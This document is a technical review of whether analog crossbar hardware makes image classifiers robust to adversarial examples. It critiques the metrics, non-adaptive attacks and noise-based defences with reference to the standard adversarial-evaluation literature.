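Under white-box PGD at 1/255, accuracy was 35 percentage points higher on the least exact crossbar than in software, but it was 4 points lower on ordinary images. At 2/255, the gain under attack fell to 17 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain fell from 22.69 points at 1/255 to 8.03 at 2/255. On ImageNet, accuracy at 1/255 was 0.40% in software and 10.30% on the crossbar. At 2/255 it was 0.10% and 0.50%, a difference of four images in a test set of 1,000.

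The first version of the paper, *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, reported a much larger ImageNet gain of 31.70 points at 1/255 because it used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The later version reports 9.90 points.

The crossbars with factors of 0.07 and 0.14 each lost roughly 2 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the one with a factor of 0.07 gave no protection against PGD. Roy and colleagues describe two opposing effects of errors in the multiplication, which make the network less accurate but also stop some attacks from carrying over from the software network. At 0.07 the chip's network was evidently close enough to the software network for the attacks to carry over almost completely.

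Against the ensemble attack, the gain on the least exact crossbar averaged 7.8 points over budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. It was largest at 4/255, in line with the expected peak at an intermediate budget. On CIFAR-100 the average was only 1.84 points. Roy and colleagues observe that the gain was larger for attacks that relied more on the target's exact gradient. The three imitations already differ from the software network, so an attack computed on them is less closely fitted to it.

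The Square Attack doesn't fit this pattern, since it uses no gradients and yet gave by far the largest gains, up to 64.50 points. Roy and colleagues concluded that the analog hardware protects the network by changing the inference itself, but the large gains may be due more to where the attack stopped than to the strength of the chip. Their Square Attack stops as soon as the software network misclassifies the image, so its images barely cross the software's class boundary, whereas PGD keeps altering the image for all 30 steps. A small shift of the boundary is enough to make a Square image classify correctly again, which would also explain why the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 gained 27 points against the Square Attack and nothing against PGD.

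*On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, gives a rough check on the effect of depth. Under PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-10 had an accuracy of 1.02% in software and 6.53% on the crossbar with a factor of 0.26, a gain of 5.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the ResNet-20. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 gained 5.5 points and a ResNet-32 gained 8.0. The deeper network gained more both times, as the theory predicts, but Tao and colleagues also used 50 PGD steps instead of 30 and trained their networks separately. At 8/255, their ordinary networks had an accuracy of about zero in software and on every crossbar.

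### A test that rounding also passes

Roy and colleagues ran the same attacks against three software defences, again with an attacker unaware of them. The simplest defence rounds each input value to 4 bits. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero, with smaller outputs more likely to be chosen. Random padding, which they used only on ImageNet, resizes each picture to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger frame. The table compares adversarial accuracies in percent.

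| Test | Crossbar, factor 0.26 | 4-bit inputs | Random defence (SAP or padding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 88.34 | 89.84 | 79.76 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 1/255 | 54.98 | 55.29 | 64.26 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 2/255 | 17.22 | 14.94 | 44.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble PGD, 4/255 | 30.35 | 31.89 | 40.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Square, 4/255 | 71.18 | 75.85 | 68.84 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 1/255 | 28.47 | 30.45 | 32.40 |
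| ImageNet, PGD, 1/255 | 10.30 | 9.60 | 44.30 |

Rounding the inputs defended about as well as the analog crossbar and reduced accuracy on ordinary images less. On CIFAR-100 it beat the crossbar in every test. SAP did much better than both against PGD, but it lost almost 13 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 17/255 apart. If an image's values are evenly spread between the levels, a change of 1/255 leaves about 16 of every 17 rounded values unchanged and moves the other by a full level. The network therefore receives a few large jumps instead of the attacker's fine pattern, on an image that the rounding has already altered. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar effect inside a network, where rounding can map an original value and its attacked version to the same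 number.

Attacks also transfer poorly between ordinary digital versions of a network. *David and Goliath* (2024) tested attacks computed on 32-bit software networks against 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions of the same networks. Many failed to transfer, though the results varied with the network and the attack. The paper attributes the failures partly to the rounding itself and partly to differences in the gradients, sometimes even in their direction. An attacker can recover much of the lost transfer by including the rounding in their own copy. In *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023), doing so brought the copy's gradient closer to the target's and made the attacks transfer better.

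The non-adaptive test therefore measures how sensitive an attack is to a change the attacker doesn't know about. Almost any change to the network will score well, whether it comes from analog hardware or a line of code, so a high score isn't evidence that analog errors protect the network in any special way. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the crossbars fall short of the other defences, but argue that the crossbars' protection comes with the hardware while the other defences need extra computation. That is a reasonable point, although rounding needs very little computation.

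All three comparison defences had also failed before the Purdue paper appeared. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) broke them with attacks that took the defence into account. Rounding to fewer bits was one of five input transformations it attacked, and accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest of the five.

### Forward through the chip, backward through software

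Rounding has no useful gradient, because its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. Athalye and colleagues worked around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the image through the real defence in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, treats the defence as if it had left the image unchanged. Because the rounded image is close to the original, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

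Roy and colleagues applied the same idea to crossbars in their hardware-in-the-loop attacks. The chips are built for inference and can't compute gradients, so the attacker runs each image forward on the (simulated) chip and records every layer's results. The backward pass then uses exact arithmetic. For one layer with weights W, let z be the sums that the chip actually produced, φ the step that sets negative sums to zero, and g_out the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is then approximately

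g_in ≈ Wᵀ ( φ′(z) ⊙ g_out )

where φ′(z) is 1 for each positive sum and 0 for each negative one, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The chip supplies z, and the weight file supplies W.

This removes most of the mismatch. The attacker sees which units are on and the chip's real output, and so knows how close the image is to being misclassified. In the earlier example, the unit with a sum of +0.03 on the chip now counts as on, even though it is off in software. The remaining error comes from W, because the chip's effective weights differ slightly from the ones in the file.

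Researchers use the same mixture, a forward pass on the hardware and a backward pass on a digital model, to train physical networks. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* calls this physics-aware training. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), it requires only that the estimated gradient be roughly aligned with the true one. The attack has the same requirement. To attack a real chip, Lammie and colleagues also re-estimated its weights from its measured inputs and outputs, then computed the backward pass in exact arithmetic.

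When the attacker's crossbar model matched the target, most of the gain disappeared. The table gives adversarial accuracy, in percent, under white-box PGD on the crossbar with a factor of 0.26.

| Images and budget | Exact software | Chip, attack from software | Chip, attack with the chip in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
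| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78 | 28.47 | 9.73 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40 | 10.30 | 0.80 |

On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, the gain over software fell from 35 points to 9. Roy and colleagues see the remaining 9 points as a sign that the errors help even when the attacker has full knowledge of the hardware. That is possible, but the attack could have been stronger. It took 30 steps, the same number as the attack on exact software, while Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 and warn that an approximate backward pass often needs more steps than an exact one. The backward pass also ignored the crossbar's errors, although the attacker had a model of them. GENIEx, the emulator used in these simulations, is a small neural network, so software can compute gradients through it, but Roy and colleagues report no attack that did this. Taking more steps or using GENIEx's gradients might shrink the gain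 further, so 9 points is an upper limit on the gain against an attacker with this knowledge, at least relative to the software result of 19.64%.

An attacker may have a model of the wrong crossbar. Roy and colleagues computed the attack on the crossbar with a factor of 0.26 and used it against the other two. Against the crossbar with a factor of 0.14, it left 31.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, compared with 46.12% for the software attack. Against the one with a factor of 0.07, it left 43.45%, compared with 17.56% for the software attack. The software attack probably worked much better there because the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 is nearly exact, so it resembles exact software more than it resembles the crossbar with a factor of 0.26. Roy and colleagues expect variation between physical chips to hinder such attacks further.

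### Querying the chip

For the Square Attack, Roy and colleagues let the attacker query the simulated crossbar directly. Because the emulation was slow, they allowed only 30 queries per image instead of 1,000, and they raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255. The 30-query results therefore can't be compared with the 1,000-query results. The 30-query attack was weak, since even the exact software network kept 67.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

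The comparison with software under the same 30 queries is still fair. The crossbar that the attacker queried, with a factor of 0.14, kept 66.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the software network. It kept 32.50% on CIFAR-100 against 40.10% in software, and 46.00% on ImageNet against 48.50%. An attacker who searches on the chip itself no longer stops at the software's class boundary, and the chip had no advantage in these tests. The same images were less effective against the crossbar with a factor of 0.07, which kept 71.80% on CIFAR-10.

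The ensemble attack did the most damage. The attacker trained the three imitation networks on the output scores of the crossbar with a factor of 0.26 instead of the software's. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the chip's accuracy fell to 1.27%. When the imitations were trained on the software network's outputs, the chip had kept 30.35% and the software network 18.91%. On CIFAR-100, the chip fell to 2.17%, compared with 9.88% for the software network.

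It is unclear why the chip did so much worse than software. On CIFAR-10, the attacks were nearly as strong on the other crossbars as on the one imitated, leaving 1.95% accuracy on the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 and 1.45% on the one with 0.14. This suggests that the imitations had not learned the peculiarities of one crossbar. They may have been better models for computing attacks, for reasons largely unrelated to hardware errors. The software figure comes from the earlier, non-adaptive test, and Roy and colleagues don't report the exact network's accuracy on the new images. The attacks were more specific to the hardware on CIFAR-100, where the crossbar with a factor of 0.07 kept 8.54% accuracy.

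Because the simulated crossbars make only fixed errors, this result means that at most 1.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images are safe on this chip from every change within 4/255. The attacker needed only the chip's output scores for a large set of images, not the weights or any measurement of the chip's internal currents.

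## When lost accuracy is counted as robustness

The Purdue group scored its crossbars by adversarial accuracy. At Yale, Bhattacharjee and Panda used adversarial loss, which is a network's accuracy on ordinary images minus its accuracy on attacked ones. Adversarial loss falls when a chip makes more mistakes on ordinary images, even if the chip resists attacks no better. Much of the gain the Yale group reported may come from this effect.

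### Three ways to score an attack

Let C be a network's clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly, and A its adversarial accuracy. Adversarial loss is

AL = C − A

and has nothing to do with the loss L whose gradient an attacker follows. The adversarial success rate counts only the images that the network gets right without an attack, and gives the share of them that the attack flips. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, this is

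ASR = (C − A) / C

The table compares the measures on invented networks, in percent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, strong attack | 85 | 1 | 84 | 98.8 |
| Chip, strong attack | 71 | 1 | 70 | 98.6 |
| Software, weak attack | 85 | 25 | 60 | 70.6 |
| Chip, weak attack | 71 | 25 | 46 | 64.8 |
| Always answers "cat" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

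Under the strong attack, the software and the chip both misclassify 99 images out of 100. The chip's accuracy still falls by 14 points less, because its clean accuracy was 14 points lower.

The success rate avoids most of this problem. Lammie and colleagues, who use it to evaluate IBM's chip, checked it on a software network at several stages of training. The same PGD attack had a success rate of 86.31% when the network's clean accuracy was 64.46%, and 85.34% when its clean accuracy was 88.39%. Adversarial loss would have made the better-trained network look about 20 points less robust.

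The success rate can also be misleading. In the weak-attack rows, suppose the 14 images that the chip gets wrong are fragile ones that the attack would have flipped anyway. The same 25 images survive in both cases, but the success rate falls by almost 6 points because the fragile images are no longer counted. Hardware errors probably affect fragile images first, since those images lie closest to the boundary between two classes.

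Adversarial accuracy is the same in both of those rows, as it should be. On its own, however, it would rank the network that always answers "cat" above the other two under the strong attack. That network really is impossible to fool, and also useless, so a robustness result needs the clean accuracy next to it. With both numbers, the definition of adversarial loss gives

A_chip − A_software = (AL_software − AL_chip) − (C_software − C_chip)

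The real gain is the reduction in adversarial loss minus the clean accuracy that the chip lost.

### The Yale crossbars

Bhattacharjee and Panda tested VGG8, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and the deeper VGG16 on CIFAR-100. They simulated crossbars of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 devices, with resistances between 20 and 200 kΩ and a random variation of 10% between devices. They tested each crossbar against attacks computed on the software network and attacks computed on the crossbar model itself.

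For VGG8 under PGD at 2/255, the adversarial loss was 83.66 points in software. On the largest crossbar, it was 70.28 points when the attacks were generated on the software model and 67.92 when they were generated on the crossbar model. Bhattacharjee and Panda interpret such reductions as a gain in robustness.

Converting these losses to adversarial accuracies requires the clean accuracies, which the paper shows only as bars in a chart. The 2021 follow-up by Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeats the losses from attacks on the crossbar model and again treats a smaller loss as greater robustness. It gives clean accuracies only for a separate experiment on bit errors in digital memory. Injecting those errors lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.61 points for one network and 6.14 points for another, so the same correction applies to that experiment.

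Adversarial accuracy can't be negative, so a network's missing clean accuracy must be at least as high as its largest adversarial loss. In the Yale data, the largest loss always occurs at the largest budget, 32/255. The table uses the attacks generated in software, and its last column assumes that the network misclassified every image at 32/255.

| Network | Loss at 2/255 | Loss at 32/255 | Reduction from software at 2/255 | Estimated adversarial accuracy at 2/255 |
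|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 83.66 | 86.88 | – | 3.2 |
| 16 × 16 crossbar | 74.79 | 78.41 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 32 × 32 crossbar | 73.48 | 77.54 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| 64 × 64 crossbar | 70.28 | 72.40 | 13.4 | 2.1 |

On this estimate, the crossbars gained 0.4 and 0.8 points and lost 1.1, instead of gaining 9 to 13. The assumption that no images survived at 32/255 on a crossbar is plausible, because the Purdue group's ordinary networks were already at about zero at 8/255. If some survived, the crossbar's clean accuracy was higher than estimated and its real gain was larger. The gain could equal the full reduction only if the crossbar had lost no clean accuracy, but Bhattacharjee and Panda report that the crossbars lost some.

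The pattern across budgets supports the estimate. A gain from gradient mismatch should peak at an intermediate budget, but the reduction in adversarial loss on the 16 × 16 crossbar was nearly constant. It was between 8.5 and 8.9 points at all five PGD budgets, although the largest budget was 16 times the smallest, and between 9.8 and 10.1 points at every FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.3. Lost clean accuracy produces this pattern because it lowers the adversarial loss by about the same amount however strong the attack is.

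One result is hard to explain as robustness. Bhattacharjee and Panda also tested a version of VGG8 that a method called QUANOS had reduced to low precision, layer by layer. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, its adversarial loss was 67.94 points in software and 26.63 on a 16 × 16 crossbar. A network with a clean accuracy of 80% and a loss of 26.63 would still classify 53% of the attacked images correctly. Yet according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a budget of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. Either the network's clean accuracy had collapsed on the crossbar or the attack was failing.

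The measure may also have affected how crossbars compared with software defences. On CIFAR-100, Bhattacharjee and Panda found the 32 × 32 crossbar about 15 points more robust than 4-bit inputs under FGSM, and about 12 points under PGD. The Purdue group compared adversarial accuracies and found that 4-bit inputs did better than its crossbar in every CIFAR-100 test. The networks and crossbars also differed, so the measure may not be the only reason for the conflicting results.

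Three months after their first paper, the Yale researchers Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) criticised adversarial loss themselves in *SwitchX*. They pointed out that a CIFAR-10 network with 10% clean and 10% adversarial accuracy has an adversarial loss of zero, although it is only guessing. They proposed "robustness maps" instead, which plot the change in clean accuracy from software to crossbar against the change in adversarial accuracy. A crossbar falls in the favourable region if it gains more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean images.

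On these maps the effect of crossbar size reversed. The first paper found smaller adversarial losses on larger crossbars and attributed the added robustness to their greater errors. *SwitchX* found that the 32 × 32 crossbars lay farther from the favourable region than the 16 × 16 ones, and also attributed this to their greater errors. Storing the weights in a way that reduced the errors improved both accuracies. *SwitchX* used different networks, with weights of only −1 and +1, so the reversal doesn't prove that the VGG8 result was an artefact. Some of the gain also remained under the better measure. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, the 16 × 16 crossbars reached the favourable region, although robustness was far higher against attacks from software than against attacks on the crossbar model.

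### More knowledge, weaker attack

In the VGG8 tests, attacks that Bhattacharjee and Panda computed on the crossbar model did less damage than attacks computed on the software model. The table gives the adversarial losses under PGD.

| Crossbar | From software, 2/255 | From crossbar model, 2/255 | From software, 32/255 | From crossbar model, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 74.79 | 71.78 | 78.41 | 73.92 |
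| 32 × 32 | 73.48 | 71.13 | 77.54 | 73.36 |
| 64 × 64 | 70.28 | 67.92 | 72.40 | 71.06 |

Lost clean accuracy can't explain this gap, which was about 7 points on CIFAR-100, because both attacks target the same crossbar. Bhattacharjee and Panda describe the gap as greater robustness to attacks made on the hardware. But an attacker who has the crossbar model also has the software network, and can compute both attacks and use whichever works on each image. The crossbar's accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge is therefore no higher than its accuracy under the software attack. The smaller losses from the attack on the crossbar model show that this attack was poor. In the Purdue tests, knowledge of the hardware made PGD much stronger, as expected.

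Bhattacharjee and Panda justify their result with a short derivation. They write the crossbar's current as I_ideal − γ, where γ is the hardware error, and treat the network's loss as proportional to the current. The FGSM change is then

ε · sign(∇ₓ(I_ideal − γ))

which differs from the change on an ideal crossbar. They argue that this altered direction leaves many images on the correct side of the class boundary. But ∇ₓ(I_ideal − γ) is the gradient of the crossbar's own output, so the change that follows it is the right one for attacking the crossbar. The derivation accounts for gradient mismatch in attacks from software, but it gives no reason for an attack with the correct gradient to do worse.

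Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for catching such problems in 2019, the year before the first crossbar papers. Several of its checks follow from simple logic. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so it can't make the best attack weaker. With no limit on the budget, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must fall to 0%. An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so having it can't make the best attack weaker either. When test results break one of these rules, the attack is usually flawed.

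| Check | Result for VGG8 on the Yale crossbars |
|---|---|
| Report clean accuracy | Only as bars in a chart |
| Many steps beat one step | Passed on the 16 × 16 crossbar, where PGD at 2/255 did more damage than FGSM at 0.3 |
| A larger budget never weakens the attack | Failed on the 64 × 64 crossbar, where the loss fell from 67.92 to 67.14 as the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255 |
| A very large budget leaves 0% | Not shown; attacks on the 16 × 16 crossbar model left at least 4.5% at 32/255 |
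| Knowledge never hurts the attacker | Failed on all three crossbars |

The 4.5% in the table is a minimum, because the 16 × 16 crossbar's clean accuracy was at least 78.41% and the attack on its model lowered it by 73.92 points at 32/255. On CIFAR-100, the losses on the crossbars stopped growing as the budget increased, and Bhattacharjee and Panda count this in the hardware's favour. A flat curve can mean that the network already misclassifies every attacked image and has no robustness left, or that the attack is stuck. Comparing the losses with the clean accuracies would show which explanation is right.

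Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by whichever attack works best on it, rather than averaging each attack's results over the whole test set. This would have removed the odd ordering from the Yale results, because the crossbar attack could then only add to the damage done by the software attack. They warn against applying their list mechanically, because a defence that doesn't work at all could still pass every check.

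### Images that flip without an attack

The Yale crossbars make only fixed errors. On a chip whose noise differs on each run, the predicted class of some images changes between runs even without an attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples (2018)* notes that the definitions of accuracy and error must account for the classifier's randomness.

The success rate is sensitive to this, because it compares two runs. Let p be the probability that the chip classifies a given unchanged image correctly in one run. If an experimenter runs every image twice without changing it, and counts the images that are right the first time and wrong the second, the measured success rate is on average about

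floor = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

with both sums over all test images. Suppose 80% of the images are always right, 10% are always wrong and 10% are right in four runs out of five. The floor is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.88, or 1.8%. An attack with a measured success rate of 5% on this chip would have achieved much less than it seems. Adversarial loss has no such floor on average, because the chip's expected accuracy on unchanged images is the same in both runs.

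The scoring rule matters as well. The table gives the accuracy of the same invented chip on unchanged images, under different rules.

| An image counts as correct if the chip is right in | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| One run | 88.0% |
| At least 6 of 11 runs | 89.9% |
| All 11 runs | 80.9% |

The choice between a single run and a majority vote can favour either the attacker or the defence. If the chip classifies an attacked image correctly in 40% of runs, a majority vote over 11 runs will be correct only about 25% of the time. Voting makes the chip more reliable on ordinary images, but it also makes errors on images like this one more likely, which removes some of the protection that noise could give.

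Lammie and colleagues score one run on the unchanged image and one on the attacked image, repeat the evaluation ten times and average the results. They don't take a majority vote or report the floor, which is the success rate that noise alone would produce. The floor may be small at the noise level of a working chip, but it should be reported alongside any success rate low enough to be comparable with it.

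Noise can also disrupt the attack's search, and the failed attack then looks like robustness. *PopSkipJump (2021)* reports that randomly changing some of a classifier's answers was enough to break HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted class. Taking a majority vote over three repeated queries didn't fix this, but a version of the attack redesigned for random answers was unaffected. To detect this problem in randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness to a single value and attacking the resulting network, in addition to averaging over the noise. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Nobody can fix the read noise of a physical chip to a single value, so experimenters have to run this test on a simulation.

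## Random noise, averaging and repeated attempts

Even with full access to a noisy chip, an attacker gets a gradient that changes from run to run, so some steps of the attack go in the wrong direction. The finished image may also fool the chip in one run but not in the next. The attacker can average many runs to get a steadier gradient, and can submit the image again to give it another chance to work. Fresh noise protects a network only to the extent that averaging and resubmission fail.

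### How defences hide their gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues described three kinds and adapted their attacks to each. The last column of the table gives the closest effect on an analog chip.

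| Kind of gradient | What goes wrong for the attacker | Accuracy left after the new attacks | Closest effect on a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The gradient is missing or wrong, for example because of rounding | 0%, 0%, 5% | Converter rounding |
| Stochastic | The gradient changes at random from run to run | 0%, 0% | Read noise, detector noise |
| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit in a very deep computation | 9%, 55% | None in particular |

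The other two papers used adversarial training, which does not mask gradients. Their networks kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and 15% at about 4/255.

The Purdue group compared crossbars with several software defences, two of them stochastic: stochastic activation pruning (SAP) and random resizing and padding. SAP, which drops layer outputs at random, is the software defence in that comparison that most resembles a chip with noisy layers. Its designers tested it with a single step along the gradient of one random run. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step, which reduced accuracy to 9% for perturbations of about 4/255 and to 0% for about 8/255. For random resizing and padding, the designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a stronger one, over many more random choices, computationally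 impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the network got it wrong in all ten runs.

In these tests the attacker knew the distribution of the random values but not which ones would come next. An attacker who has measured a chip's read noise is in the same position.

### Averaging over the noise

Averaging over the noise, or expectation over transformation (EOT), changes one part of PGD. At each step, the attacker

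1. runs the current image through the network m times, with new noise each time;
2. computes the gradient of the loss for each run;
3. averages the m gradients; and
4. moves each input value by α in the direction of the average's sign, and projects the image back into the budget.

With ξ_j for the noise in run j, a step is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign( (1/m) Σ_j ∇ₓL(θ, x^t, y; ξ_j) ) )

Averaging gradients over m runs works because the attacker wants to raise the network's average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the mean over the m runs estimates the gradient of that loss.

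Averaging the gradient over m independent runs reduces the noise in the estimate by a factor of √m. If the gradient for one input value varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the sum of m runs has a variance of m·s². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so the average has a variance of s²/m and a standard deviation of s/√m. Averaging 16 runs therefore cuts the noise to a quarter, and averaging 256 runs cuts it to a sixteenth.

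Suppose the true gradient for one input value is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A single run gives the wrong sign 31% of the time. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and the chance of a wrong sign to 2.3%. On a real chip, slow 1/f noise makes averaging less effective, so the attacker needs more runs or has to spread them out over time.

PGD also averages out the noise over its successive steps, even if the attacker does nothing to account for it. If the attacker takes 100 steps with one run each, this input value moves in the right direction in about 69 steps and in the wrong direction in 31, a net movement of 38 steps in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 9. The attack will therefore nearly always push this value to the correct end of its allowed range, provided that the steps are small and there are enough of them.

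Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether averaging was needed to break defences that earlier researchers had broken with it. They removed the averaging, and usually reduced the step size or took more steps. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients per image did as well as the earlier attack's 30,000, with a success rate of 100%. Against stochastic activation pruning, 500 gradients did as well as 5,000. Success rates on the other three defences were between 96.1% and 99.0%. Gao and colleagues concluded that most of these defences were not random enough to stop even a standard attack.

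Averaging did help against stronger noise. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, added to ImageNet images whose values run from 0 to 1, an attack with 100 steps and ten runs per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one run per step. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients and aimed for a particular wrong class, which is harder to reach than any wrong class.

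Simple averaging can also be too weak an attack to expose a flawed random defence. BaRT, a software defence that passes each image through a random combination of up to 25 transformations, went unbroken for three years. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, designed an attack for defences of this type that reduced accuracy by 83%, compared with 19% for the usual averaging attack. Withstanding averaging over a few runs is therefore only weak evidence that a chip is robust.

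### Trying again

Suppose the attacker has a finished image that fools the chip with probability q in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it works at least once in N attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If an image fools the network with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.1 and N = 22, this is 0.90. The attacker can submit the same image each time and only needs to know whether it worked. An image that works one time in a hundred reaches 90% after 230 attempts. A network without fresh noise gives the same result every time, so repeating the image doesn't help the attacker.

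Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a random defence the "Nag Factor", after the way children repeat a request until a parent gives in. They tested a defence that adds random noise to n copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes. They then compared the defence with a deterministic version that reuses the same n noise patterns for every image and every attempt. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose, while the deterministic version's stayed constant. With repeated attempts, the random version did worse than the deterministic one at every n they tried, including the 100 copies that the defence's inventors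 had used.

The importance of repeated attempts depends on the application. Someone uploading banned pictures to a website with an automatic filter can keep trying, at least until the site blocks the account. An altered road sign is seen only briefly by each passing car, but many cars pass and each car's camera takes many frames.

The defender can also use a majority vote. If an image fools the chip in 10% of runs, a vote over 11 runs goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the attacker would need about 7,800 attempts to have a 90% chance of success. Voting requires 11 times as many runs, and it makes errors more likely for images that fool the chip more than half the time. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, take averaging to its limit by defining the classifier as the average output over all possible noise, which is deterministic even though each run is random.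 In their experiments, some images got different answers from one average of about 10 runs to the next, but consistently correct answers from averages of about 150. They argue that an attack should count as successful only if it defeats the longer average. Under that rule, chance results in individual runs no longer help either the attacker or the defence.

### Is the randomness doing the work?

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether random defences need their randomness against an attacker with full access and a single attempt. They took three published defences, made a second version of each that used the same noise every time, and attacked both versions with PGD.

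A majority vote over noisy copies became equally robust with fresh and fixed noise at about five copies. The proposed explanation is that the vote pools several answers from the neighbourhood of the image, which works just as well with fixed noise. A defence that adds noise and then cleans up the image with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks, also behaved almost identically with both kinds of noise. DiffPure, which cleans up images with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise.

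The 21-point drop for DiffPure shows that randomness can matter, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor an image to it. Against fresh noise, the attacker has to choose one image for all possible draws. Let a(ξ, x′) be 1 if the network with noise ξ classifies the attacked image x′ correctly, and 0 if not. Then

min_x′ E_ξ[ a(ξ, x′) ] ≥ E_ξ[ min_x′ a(ξ, x′) ]

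where the left side is the accuracy with fresh noise and the right side is the accuracy when the attacker sees the noise before choosing the image. Suppose there are only two possible draws, and one image fools the network only under the first while another fools it only under the second. With known noise, the attacker always wins. With fresh noise, either image wins half the time. This advantage applies to a single attempt, and after five attempts the attacker has succeeded with a probability of 97%.

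The maximum advantage depends on how much the draws differ. On a chip, every run uses the same programmed conductances with small fluctuations around them. If the fluctuations are small enough, one image can fool nearly all draws, and the two sides of the inequality are almost equal. Large fluctuations would widen the gap but also make the chip unreliable on ordinary images.

Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. Lucas and colleagues point out that it disrupts query attacks, which evaluators otherwise use to detect gradient masking, and that an evaluator often has to design a new attack for each type of randomness. Without randomness, simple searches become possible. Lucas and colleagues tested a grid of points in slices of the image space with one to six dimensions. On one published defence, k-Winners-Take-All, the grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single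 PGD attempt found 63%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92%. This suggests that the defence made the network's mistakes harder for PGD to find rather than removing them. Like Carlini and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues recommend an additional test with the randomness fixed.

Other tests of software defences support this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is done in a principled way. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* finds that carefully used randomness helps against attackers with limited knowledge, but not against one who knows the defence and all the network's parameters. Gao and colleagues accept that noise hinders attackers who can make only a few queries.

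### Robustness that comes from errors

Gao and colleagues call a network invariant to a random defence if the defence's noise doesn't change the network's answers. They point out that a perfectly invariant network behaves as if the defence were absent, so the noise can't protect it. But a network that isn't invariant makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and engineers usually correct this by training it on noisy data, which makes it more invariant.

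They prove the trade-off for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers from two classes, with averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses only the sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, so it also shifts the inputs. The table gives the results of their formulas, in percent, for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
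|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Noise added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted for the shift | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
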